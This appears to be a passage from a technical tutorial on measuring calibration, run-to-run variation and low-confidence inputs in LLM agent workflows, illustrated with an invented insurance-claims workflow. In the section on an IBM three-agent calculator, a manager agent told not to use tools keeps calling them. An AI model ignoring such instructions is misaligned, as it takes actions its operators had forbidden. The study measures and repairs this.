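A workflow can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge whole runs. Suppose the type call and the outcome call, each judged on what it received, are both right 90% of the time and always report a confidence of 0.9. In 100 claims each makes ten errors. If they fall on the same ten claims, both steps are right in 90 runs. If they never coincide, both are right in only 80. In general,

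P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between being right at the first step and being right at the second. With these numbers it comes to 0.81 + 0.09ρ. Multiplying the two confidences gives 81%, which is correct only if ρ is zero.

An uncertainty of ten percentage points might be tolerable, but the range widens quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, all ten could be right in anywhere from 0% to 90% of runs. Multiplying the probabilities gives 35%, but that assumes the steps are independent.

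Lin and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They counted a step as wrong if, according to the benchmark's planner, it left the agent further from its goal. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, 62% of episodes had no wrong step in the first 20. Multiplying the accuracies of those steps gives a prediction of 49%, which is too low because the errors clustered in the same episodes. Over 50 steps, the actual share was 27% and the prediction 14%.

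A model's stated confidences can instead make the product too high, because overconfidence compounds across steps. In a companion experiment with chains of four quiz questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when the stated confidences were multiplied. In the one setting with correlated errors, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation (0.468 against 0.048). Engineers should therefore correct the confidences at each step before multiplying them.

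### Stated confidence against the step number

Another option is to skip the multiplication and ask the agent at every step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a score for these forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It applies the ECE formula to one entry per checkpoint, and each entry pairs the forecast made there with the run's final outcome. In the claims workflow, the checkpoints would be the three model calls.

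The experiments covered four models on two tasks, answering HotpotQA questions in at most six steps and completing ALFWorld tasks in at most 50. Each agent's forecast was compared with that of a statistical model whose only input was the current step number. The table shows three of the four comparisons. Lower TC-ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Agent | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
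|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs clearly better than the forecasts did. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its successful runs tended to get lower forecasts than its failures, so ignoring the forecasts would have been better than trusting them. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent's forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same HotpotQA questions. Its forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number (AUROC 0.495) but were far worse calibrated.

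The comparison was uneven because the competing method had learned from labelled runs and the agents had not. Using labelled runs to correct Llama's forecasts lowered TC-ECE to below 0.001, but AUROC reached only 0.498 because the correction made the forecasts nearly constant.

The step number did well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early while failing ones continue towards the step limit. Nearly all claims runs have the same few steps, so the step number would be almost useless for them. A fairer baseline for the insurer would be the outcome call's accuracy on past claims with the same label. If the model's stated confidence doesn't predict correctness better than that baseline, the insurer has little reason to collect it.

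TC-ECE can also hide errors that change direction during a run. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent's average forecast was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. All four models were overconfident late in the run, when a warning would be most useful. On ALFWorld, both agents reported an average confidence above 0.84 in the action that was their first mistake, and only about one in ten of those runs still succeeded.

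The result shows that one has to test stated confidence on the workflow in question, against a simple baseline. It does not show that stated confidence is useless in general, because three of the four models are small or medium-sized and the only frontier model did the short task.

### Scores from the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports better results from combining signals over the entire run. It computes 48 features from each run's token probabilities, describing how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic regression uses these features to estimate the probability that the run succeeds. The table compares a sparser version of the regression, which drops uninformative features, with the agents' stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA),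 graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

| Task | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA look real on both measures. On HLE, ECE fell dramatically but ranking barely improved, which suggests that the method mainly learned how often the agent fails. Like the step-number model, it learned from labelled runs. But run length can't fully explain the results, because no single group of features was enough on its own, including the group covering the number of steps.

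The method transfers poorly between unlike tasks. A version trained on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. But a version trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA (ECE 0.070) than one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.082). Training on seven datasets together gave the best ECE on GAIA, 0.118 against 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself, but a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). An insurer could probably not use a ready-made score and would need a few hundred reviewed claims of its own. It would also need a model that returns token probabilities.

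Bouchard and Chauhan compared token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement between repeated runs as predictors of success. They used five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent serves a customer or calls tools over several turns. To measure agreement, they ran each task three more times and compared the runs' actions or final messages, or had another model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

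Averaging each family's best score for each model and task set gives an AUROC of 0.71 for agreement in actions, 0.69 for self-assessment, 0.69 for judged agreement, 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.60 for agreement in the final message. These averages overstate the performance to expect in practice, since nobody knows in advance which variant will do best. On the three customer-service sets, the best fixed way of combining token probabilities over a run averaged 0.53, barely better than chance. Each set had only 50 to 200 tasks, so small differences mean little.

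No family of confidence measures worked in every setting. On telecom support tasks, judged agreement between gpt-4o-mini's runs predicted success with an AUROC of 0.34, so runs that agreed more were more likely to have failed. The agent succeeded at only 11% of those tasks, and most matching pairs were two runs that had failed in the same way.

In a separate test with gpt-4o-mini on airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the transcript fixed and resampled only the agent's next action. The AUROC was at most 0.59, and they concluded that rerunning whole tasks gives a stronger signal. The kitchen claim suggests one reason. Rerunning only the outcome call makes its refusal look consistent, but rerunning the whole workflow rarely produces a refusal.

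## Which decision points vary most from run to run?

Because the type call varies, full reruns of the invented kitchen claim rarely end in refusal. An engineer therefore has to measure every decision point, not just the last. She first needs to know what can make two runs of the same claim differ.

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation between runs. On hosted models, setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove this variation. Some models don't offer the setting, including GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

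In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on the same multiple-choice questions, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and its full text never matched across all ten runs for any question. On navigation puzzles, its answers matched for 99.6% of the questions, but its full text matched for only 46%. Because a workflow acts on the chosen branch, comparing full texts would greatly overstate how much its behaviour varies.

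The variation at temperature zero comes mostly from servers processing many customers' requests together in batches. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The size of the batch changes the order in which the server adds, so a token's score depends very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and then all the text that follows.

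*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes asking a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

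The company then replaced the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for an open-source model server, so an insurer that hosts its own model can get repeatable runs if it accepts the delay.

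A decision can be close even if every run gives the same result. If the model gives "pay" 51% and "refer" 49%, a deterministic server will choose "pay" every time, but a trivial change to the claim form could change the result to "refer". An engineer looking for close decisions should therefore measure variation between runs at the normal temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero can also reduce accuracy. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing real software, with ten runs per task in each configuration. Success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark with the same configuration, and temperature zero did not narrow the spread. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at zero.

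Changes in tools and data also make runs vary. A lookup can time out or return a newer record. Moshkovich and Zeltyn point out that tools may change, appear or vanish while an agent is running, and that an agent's memory grows as it works. Researchers can exclude this source of variation by restoring the same starting state before each run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) did so with business software, and three runs of one model on one task still scored between 0.000 and 0.679.

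Model providers may also update a model without changing its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of the same GPT-4 model changed over time. Reruns on a single afternoon cannot detect such changes, but the insurer could rerun a fixed set of stored claims every month and compare the branch shares with those of earlier months.

### Rerunning, aligning and counting

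To measure variation at each decision point, the engineer can follow five steps:

1. Choose some stored claims and freeze everything outside the model calls, including prompts, lookups and the customer's later replies.
2. Run each claim through the whole workflow k times at the normal settings.
3. Align the runs by decision point.
4. For each claim and decision point, compute the share of runs that took each branch, and the entropy of those shares.
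5. Average the entropies over the claims, and compare the result with the entropy of all runs pooled together.

The engineer should match steps across runs by name and occurrence, such as "documents call, second time", because step numbers do not line up when runs take different routes. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. Comparing them by step number finds two contradictions, although both runs end with the same confirmed trip. In the claims workflow, the third step can be the limit rule in one run and a second documents call in another.

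The fifth step separates variation within a claim from differences between claims. With B for the branch and X for the claim,

H(B) = H(B | X) + I(B; X).

This is the same formula that separated uncertainty within and between reasoning texts, with the claim in place of the text. If 100 claims are each run many times, and half of all runs end in payment and half in referral, the pooled entropy is 1 bit. If 50 of the claims are paid every time and the other 50 are referred every time, the whole bit comes from differences between claims. The insurer may have intended this, since it built the workflow to treat different claims differently. If each claim is instead paid in half of its runs, the whole bit comes from variation within claims, and the customer's result depends on chance. These two situations look the same in an ordinary production log, because it holds only one run of each claim.

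Small samples distort the comparison. With k runs and m branches, the estimated entropy is on average too low by about (m − 1)/(2k ln 2) bits, or 0.07 bits for two branches and ten runs. The pooled estimate is barely affected because it uses many more runs. With few runs per claim, some of the random variation will therefore look like intended differences between claims.

### Inherited variation

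Once two runs have taken different branches, their later steps receive different inputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how batching shifts token probabilities over 50 runs. It stops each comparison where the first run diverges, so that every token it compares follows the same text. An engineer who compares later steps in a workflow without allowing for this will attribute variation to those steps that came from earlier ones.

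In another invented claim, a customer asks for 2,300 euros for a carpet ruined by a burst pipe and attaches a photograph but no invoice. The insurer runs the claim 100 times, and the type call returns the same label every time. In 60 runs, the documents call requests more documents, and the test program supplies the invoice the customer later sent, which lists a smaller carpet than her claim form does. In the other 40 runs, the workflow continues without the invoice.

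| Documents call | Referred | Paid | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for documents | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Went on | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| All runs | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The 60–40 split at the documents call has an entropy of 0.971 bits, and the 61–39 split at the outcome call has 0.965 bits. The two decision points look equally variable. But once one knows what the documents call did, much less uncertainty remains about the outcome:

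0.6 × H(57/60) + 0.4 × H(36/40) = 0.6 × 0.286 + 0.4 × 0.469 = 0.36 bits.

The other 0.61 bits, or 63% of the outcome call's apparent variation, come from the documents call. The outcome prompt says to refer claims whose documents disagree, and only the runs that asked for the invoice had documents that disagreed. An engineer who saw only the two entropies might rewrite the outcome prompt, even though the documents call accounts for 73% of the variation in the two choices together (0.971 of 1.33 bits).

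Rerunning the outcome call from a saved state directly measures how much that call varies on its own. The engineer saves the call's full input from two runs, one that asked for documents and one that did not, then runs only that call 100 times on each input. Because the input is fixed, any difference among the 100 results for that input arises in the call itself.

Saved states are especially useful for studying rare paths. The kitchen claim gets the label "gradual damage" in only 10% of runs, so seeing the outcome call act on that label 100 times would take about 1,000 full runs, but only 100 calls from a saved state. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes keeping such states as checkpoints, each of which becomes valid once a check has accepted the work so far. An insurer that adopted this design would already have stored starting points for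 reruns.

A saved state represents only one run's history, though, and other runs on the same branch can differ. If the documents call writes the message to the customer differently each time, and the outcome call reads that message, the engineer needs several saved states from the same branch.

### Process mining and the IBM calculator

The insurer knows its decision points because its developers wrote them down. Free-running agents have no such list, but one can work it out from their logs using process mining, which infers how a process works from the event data that systems record. In *Re-Thinking Process Mining in the AI-Based Agents Era*, Berti, Maatallah and colleagues (2024) distinguish process discovery, which builds a model of the process from the log, from conformance checking, which compares the log with an existing model.

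Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, tried discovery at IBM Research on a deliberately simple case, a calculator built from three agents all running on Llama 3.3 70B. A decomposer breaks an expression into single operations, a calculator agent carries them out with arithmetic tools, and a manager delegates the work. The researchers instructed the manager not to call tools itself, then ran the calculator 290 times on the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5.

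They combined the logs into a table with one row for each tool call, listing the agent, tool, time and run, and computed two graphs from it. The first shows which call followed which, and how often. The second uses causal discovery to infer from the calls' timing which calls depend on which, and it marks where runs split. Because causal discovery uses only recorded times, its links are weaker evidence of influence than a rerun with something changed.

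The first graph included calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input had none. According to the logs, the model had added parentheses to parts of the sum without being told to. In the second graph, the manager called arithmetic tools in most runs instead of delegating.

Next, Fournier and colleagues checked whether a split was in the specification, meaning the instructions and settings that define the application. They call a split a "decision point" only if the specification calls for it, and a "variation point" otherwise. The broader sense of "decision point" covers both. They examined one split in detail, where either the calculator agent or the manager did the addition after the calculator agent's division. They wrote this split as a rule and asked Llama 3.3 70B to look for it in the specification.

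The model's answer was that the rule followed from the instruction to do multiplication first, then division, addition and subtraction. But that instruction only sets the order of the operations and doesn't specify which agent should carry them out. The search was useful because it showed the developers the relevant sentence, and they could see what was missing. If they had accepted the model's answer, they would have recorded a fault as intended behaviour.

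To remove the fault, the researchers first added an empty tool list, `tools=[]`, to the manager's definition, but the manager still called some tools. They then reworded the calculation task and the manager's backstory to forbid tool use more strictly, and after that only the calculator agent called tools. Stricter wording succeeded where a setting in the code had failed, which is a little surprising. An insurer with a similar fault would probably also want code that rejects the forbidden call, because a model can ignore an instruction.

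### How many runs are enough?

Fournier and colleagues give two formulas for the number of runs that must pass through a split. The first applies to a branch that one has already seen in a share p of the runs, and gives the number needed to estimate that share to within a margin E:

n = Z² p(1 − p) / E²,

where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Of the 290 runs, 122 passed through the split after the division, which left a margin of 5.66 percentage points. Bringing it down to 5 would take 157. These figures imply that about 108 runs took one branch and 14 the other. An even split would need 385 runs for the same margin.

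The second formula is for branches that nobody has seen yet. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch with true share p at least once, n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

For a 1% branch, this takes more than 298 runs. At least 176 more runs would have had to reach the split, and since fewer than half of all runs did, that would have taken about 418 more runs of the calculator. The researchers decided that a margin of 5.66 points was good enough for a toy example.

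| True share of the branch | Runs for a margin of 5 points | Runs to see it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 5 |
| 10% | 139 | 29 |
| 1% | Formula unreliable | 299 |

The first formula is unreliable for very rare branches, and it fails when all runs agree, because p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the margin, even after only three runs. The second formula works in that case. Ten identical runs are still compatible with the workflow taking another branch 26% of the time. After a repair, ruling out a fault that occurs in 1% of runs or more takes 299 clean runs.

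All of these counts are for a single input, and 290 runs of one sum are little guide to how other sums would behave. Running every claim 299 times would be expensive, since each run makes at least three model calls. The insurer could instead run several hundred claims twice each. The share of claims whose two runs differ is a fair estimate of how often two runs of a typical claim would differ. The insurer could then use the long series of reruns on the claims whose two runs differed.

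### Where deployed and test agents diverge

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through a deployed assistant that answers questions about product documentation. The assistant found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

Ten runs per question make 45 pairs for each question, or 33,255 pairs in total. A judge model found that the answers differed in 8,092 of them, about 24%. Gupta and colleagues aligned the traces of these pairs and assigned each pair to the first step where its two runs did something different.

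| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning text | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference, found in 20.1% of differing pairs, was the number of parallel searches in the first round (counted under searches). For one question about usage reports, one run issued four searches and another issued three. Of the pairs that differed only in the final text, 185 had contradictory facts. In one such pair, the two answers contradicted each other on whether a certain kind of test environment could be reset.

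The first difference between two runs may not be why their answers differ. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs with equivalent answers before aligning any traces, so their figures do not show how often those pairs also began with different numbers of searches. If those pairs did so just as often, the number of searches would not explain why answers differ. The shares also depend on fixed cut-offs for how similar two searches or reasoning texts must be to count as matching, and the researchers did not test other cut-offs.

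Two other studies suggest that early differences are common but not always important. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. In 60% of cases, two runs first differed within the first two steps, which is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks for a Llama model, but on only 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Agreement at that step was barely better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be correct (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60). Agreement between the final answers was a better predictor (0.62 to 0.78).

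### Variation times effect

In Yagubyan's runs, the arguments that models passed to tools varied more than the choice and order of the tools (average similarity 0.69 against 0.87). Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, perhaps because much of it was as trivial as the difference between "Alice" and "alice". Variation in the choice and order of tools did predict failure, with 90.2% of runs correct where the sequence was stable and 61.2% where it was not. Difficult tasks might cause both the unstable sequences and the failures, so this does not prove that steadier tool choices would have helped.

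Mandl and colleagues make the same point more generally. They call two results equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use, and they would leave all other variation alone. The engineer can combine the two considerations by multiplying each choice's own entropy by its effect on the outcome, measured here as the largest difference between its branches in the share of runs that end in referral.

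For the carpet claim, suppose also that the 60 requests for documents fall evenly into four kinds: those that ask for the invoice alone, the invoice and photographs, the invoice and proof of payment, or all three. All 15 runs end in referral after one kind of request, and 14 of 15 do after each of the others.

| Choice in the carpet claim (invented) | Own entropy, bits per run | Effect | Product |
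|---|---|---|---|
| What else to ask for | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Whether to ask for documents | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Whether to pay or refer | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The most variable choice ranks last, and the decision to ask for documents ranks first. For the kitchen claim, the same calculation, using the share of refusals, ranks the type call (0.40) above the outcome call (0.30).

The 0.85 counts as an effect of the branch, not just an association, because all 100 runs reached the documents call with the same input and chance alone decided which of them asked, much as in a randomised trial. It would no longer count as one if the outcome call also received the documents call's reasoning text, because that text might influence the outcome regardless of the branch.

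The product is a rule of thumb, and it ignores how bad each outcome is. A branch that wrongly refuses 1% of claims has an entropy of just 0.08 bits, but at 10,000 claims a year it affects 100 customers. In such cases the insurer should measure the effect in euros or wrong refusals instead.

The variation at the top of the list can be hard to reduce. Mandl and colleagues describe an experiment by Dhage on agents doing regulated tasks. Restricting the agents to fixed states, forcing their choice of tool and validating their output had mixed effects on repeatability. Most configurations became fully repeatable only when software also checked each plan against a fixed format before any tool ran.

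An easier option for the carpet claim is to replace the documents call with a rule. If the insurer always requests an invoice, about 95% of runs will end in referral. If it never requests one, about 90% will end in payment, even though the carpet may be smaller than the customer claimed. Either rule would remove the variation, but the reruns don't show which one the insurer should choose.

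## Which features of the input go with low-confidence decisions?

The outcome of the invented carpet claim depended largely on whether the workflow asked for an invoice. Reruns of one claim can't show whether missing documents lower the model's confidence in general, or whether long letters, old policies or claims in other languages do. To find out, an engineer has to check which features are more common among low-confidence decisions across many claims. This takes little work if the workflow already records confidence, but it yields correlations, which are easy to misread.

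### Building the table

1. Put all decisions taken at one decision point in a table, with one row per decision.
2. Choose a confidence measure and a threshold before looking at any features.
3. Add features that existed before the choice. Some come straight from structured fields, such as the amount claimed. For free text, a model can label each letter (e.g. "mentions earlier damage"), or software can group similar letters into clusters.
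4. Fit a logistic regression or a shallow decision tree that predicts which rows are low-confidence.
5. Check the result on cases that played no part in the fit.

Suppose the insurer uses the model's stated confidence in each outcome and treats anything below 0.7 as low-confidence. It chose 0.7 because about 15% of claims fell below that level in an earlier month, and its handlers can review that many. An engineer who instead tries ten thresholds and reports the one with the clearest pattern may well be reporting noise.

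*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) suggests some features to start with, listing language, phrasing, formatting, typing errors and the user's general context as sources of input uncertainty. The engineer also has to choose how large each feature should be, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a feature of a language model's input could be anything from part of a word to a whole retrieved document. For claims, whole documents are a sensible unit because the insurer can request them from a customer.

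A logistic regression gives each feature a coefficient β:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where p is the probability of low confidence. A decision tree instead splits the cases by one question at a time. It often picks the question that most reduces Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for two classes and reaches zero when a group contains only one of them.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian et al., 2026) automates this work for the free text that agents produce. The method starts with the text from each step of runs marked as passed or failed. A model reads 20 examples from each group and proposes features that distinguish the groups, such as who acts, what they do and under what condition. Software turns these features into yes-or-no columns, and a decision tree ranks them. Another model then writes corrections for that step's prompt. The corrected agents scored an average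 of 12.4 percentage points higher than the originals across four benchmarks and three budgets. The insurer could use the same procedure with customers' letters in place of the agents' text and low confidence in place of failure.

### Decision mining

The method comes from decision mining, which learns the rule behind each split in a process log. *Decision Mining in ProM* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) treats every split as a classification problem. Each past case is a training example labelled with the branch it took, and a decision tree learns which properties of the case predict that branch.

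In the example, an employee registers an insurance claim's amount, customer number and policy type, and the company then makes either a full check or a simpler check of the policy alone. According to the tree, the company makes the full check when the amount is above 500 and the policy type is "normal". Such a rule joins the conditions along a path with "and", and joins paths that end in the same branch with "or".

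A longer account, *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, uses only features that the process recorded before the choice. Without this restriction, the insurer would find that handler review predicts low confidence very well, but only because low confidence triggers the review. Rozinat and van der Aalst also warn that loops, and steps missing from the log, can make it hard to tell which branch a case took. *Data-Aware Process Mining*, a later paper by de Leoni and van der Aalst, handles imperfect logs by aligning them with a model of the process before learning the rules.

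Predicting confidence instead of the branch requires only a small change to the method. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggested a similar change, which was to look for features of cases that took longer than a chosen limit. A bigger difference is that their tree recovered a rule that the company more or less followed, while the outcome call has no such rule. A tree fitted to its decisions only describes tendencies, which can change with the prompt or the model. To detect changes in decision rules, Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2023), in *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis*, monitor learned rules while the process runs, tracking their accuracy, the data elements that occur and how often cases take each branch.

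### Language and missing documents

Suppose the insurer accepts claims in several languages and examines 1,000 outcome calls. It counts a document as missing if the customer mentions it but the claim file doesn't contain it.

| Low-confidence outcomes (invented) | Not in English | In English |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 58 of 200 (29%) | 88 of 800 (11%) |
| Claims with a missing document | 56 of 160 (35%) | 56 of 160 (35%) |
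| All other claims | 2 of 40 (5%) | 32 of 640 (5%) |

Claims in languages other than English have more low-confidence outcomes because 80% of them lack a document, compared with 20% of claims in English. The gap of 18 percentage points in the first row is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But within each of the other two rows, the rates are identical.

In a regression on language alone, the odds of low confidence are 3.3 times as high for inputs in another language. Adding missing documents as a variable reduces the language coefficient to zero, and a missing document multiplies the odds by 10.2. A decision tree gives the same result. Splitting on missing documents lowers the Gini impurity from 0.249 to 0.210, while splitting on language lowers it only to 0.239. After the split on missing documents, a second split on language doesn't lower it further.

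Zero is only the best estimate of the effect of language, because just 40 claims in other languages had all their documents. Two of those 40 had low-confidence outcomes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If the true rate were 15%, language would matter a lot.

Suppose a new batch of 1,000 claims has the same rates. A program that never predicts low confidence would be right for 85.4% of them. One that predicts it whenever a document is missing would be right for only 75.8%, but it would identify 112 of the 146 low-confidence outcomes. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when low confidence is rare. A better measure is macro-F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class, averaged over the two classes. It is 0.46 for the first program and 0.66 for the second.

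David and colleagues added a rule to ignore any tree with a macro-F1 below 0.6 on held-out data. But in their tests with one model, the agents did 5.9 points better on average when they used every tree. A correction can therefore help an agent even if the features behind it barely predict failure, so an improvement after a correction is weak evidence that the explanation was right.

### When adjusting hides the cause

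Should the engineer conclude that language is harmless? It depends on why the documents are missing.

Perhaps many customers who write in other languages use a phone app that doesn't accept attachments. The app would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes language and low confidence correlate though neither affects the other. Translating the letters would not raise confidence, and adjusting for missing documents would correctly remove the correlation.

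Or perhaps the customers did attach their documents, but the extraction software that prepares claim files for the type call lost them. Suppose it recognises attachments by looking for words such as "invoice" and "receipt" in the letter, so it often drops a "Rechnung" or a "facture". Language then causes the missing documents, which cause the low confidence. A variable in the middle of a causal chain, like the missing documents here, is called a mediator. Adjusting for it blocks the route by which language affects confidence, so the regression gives language a coefficient of zero even though it is the original cause.

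If the software handled all letters as well as those in English, documents would be missing from 20% of the claims in other languages instead of 80%. Their rate of low confidence would become

0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.11,

the same as for claims in English. The whole gap of 18 points, or 36 of the 200 claims, would come from the extraction software.

The table of 1,000 claims is identical in both stories, so no regression on it can distinguish them. The engineer has to look at the original emails. If 30 of the 160 claims in other languages recorded as missing a document actually had that document attached, the software is at least part of the cause. The engineer can check this only if the insurer kept the emails as well as the context sent to the model.

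Which figure to report also depends on who is asking. An engineer working on the outcome prompt wants the adjusted figure, because it shows whether the outcome call itself has trouble with other languages. An auditor checking whether the insurer treats customers alike should start with the unadjusted figure, because a missing invoice affects the customer the same way whichever program lost it.

### Other errors

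Testing 40 features at a 5% significance level produces two false findings on average, even if no feature matters, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 here, protects against this but misses weaker patterns. It is easier to pick candidate features using half of the claims and test only those features on the other half.

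Repeated runs of one claim are not separate pieces of evidence about its features. If a share ρ of the variation lies between claims and each claim runs k times, then n rows are worth roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In 21,455 outcomes on three benchmarks, David and colleagues found that the difficulty of the task accounted for 64% of the variance. If claims behaved the same way, 100 claims with ten runs each would be worth about 148 independent rows, not 1,000. All runs of a claim must also stay on the same side of the held-out split, or the tree can score well just by recognising the claim.

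Earlier branches determine which claims reach a decision point. Claims above 5,000 euros never reach the outcome call, so its records contain no evidence about them. Earlier branches can also create correlations that don't exist among all claims. Suppose half of all claims have a vague description and half lack an invoice, independently of each other. Confidence is low for 30% of vague claims and 10% of clear ones, whether or not they have an invoice. If the documents call holds back every vague claim without an invoice, and those customers haven't replied yet, all the claims that arrive without an invoice are clear. Their rate of low confidence is 10%, compared with 20% for claims with an invoice, so a missing invoice seems to halve the risk.

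The fault may also lie in a step before the one under study. David and colleagues acknowledge that their system can write a correction for a step whose only problem was bad input from a previous step.

A feature that nobody logged can't appear in the result, but it can make a logged feature that correlates with it look responsible. If scan quality isn't in the table and most poor scans come with old policies, the tree will link low confidence to the policy's age. The tree also can't use a feature that has the same value in every row. If the outcome prompt doesn't specify whether a one-day difference between dates counts as a conflict, the omission affects every claim, so it can't distinguish one from another. David and colleagues needed a separate check for defects present in all runs. Their system also can't represent numbers such as thresholds or counts as features.

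Finally, confidence may be miscalibrated for one group. In the invented table, 5% of claims with all their documents had low confidence, whatever the language. Suppose handlers decide those claims again from scratch and find 32 errors among the 640 in English (5%) and 6 among the 40 in other languages (15%). The model's error rate is then three times as high for claims in other languages, although the share with low confidence is the same. Only a second analysis, of errors instead of low confidence, would reveal this.

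### Shapley values

Regressions with many features are hard to read, so engineers often summarise them with Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. One adds the features one at a time, notes how much the prediction changes when each one arrives, and averages over all possible orders. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give the general formula:

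φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without j, and v(S) is the prediction when one knows only the features in S.

Take an invented claim that is not in English and lacks a document. The average risk of low confidence is 14.6%. It is 29% if one knows only the language, 35% if one knows only that a document is missing, and 35% if one knows both. The share of language, in percentage points, is

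φ = ½ [(29 − 14.6) + (35 − 35)] = 7.2.

The missing document gets the other 13.2, and together they make up the full difference of 20.4 points between this claim and the average.

So language gets about a third of the credit, although its coefficient in the regression is zero, because v uses language to predict whether a document is missing. If we instead fill in the unknown feature from all 1,000 claims, regardless of language, then knowing the language leaves the prediction at 14.6%, so language gets zero and the missing document gets all 20.4 points. Common software packages offer both versions, and readers can't interpret a Shapley value without knowing which one the engineer used. Neither version shows whether the app or the extraction software caused the missing documents.

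### Feature rankings and single runs

In a paper first posted in February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues examined whether such rankings can explain what agents do. They began with a static task, sorting job advertisements into IT and other jobs. They perturbed the data and compared the feature rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network, so stability depended on the model even on this easy task.

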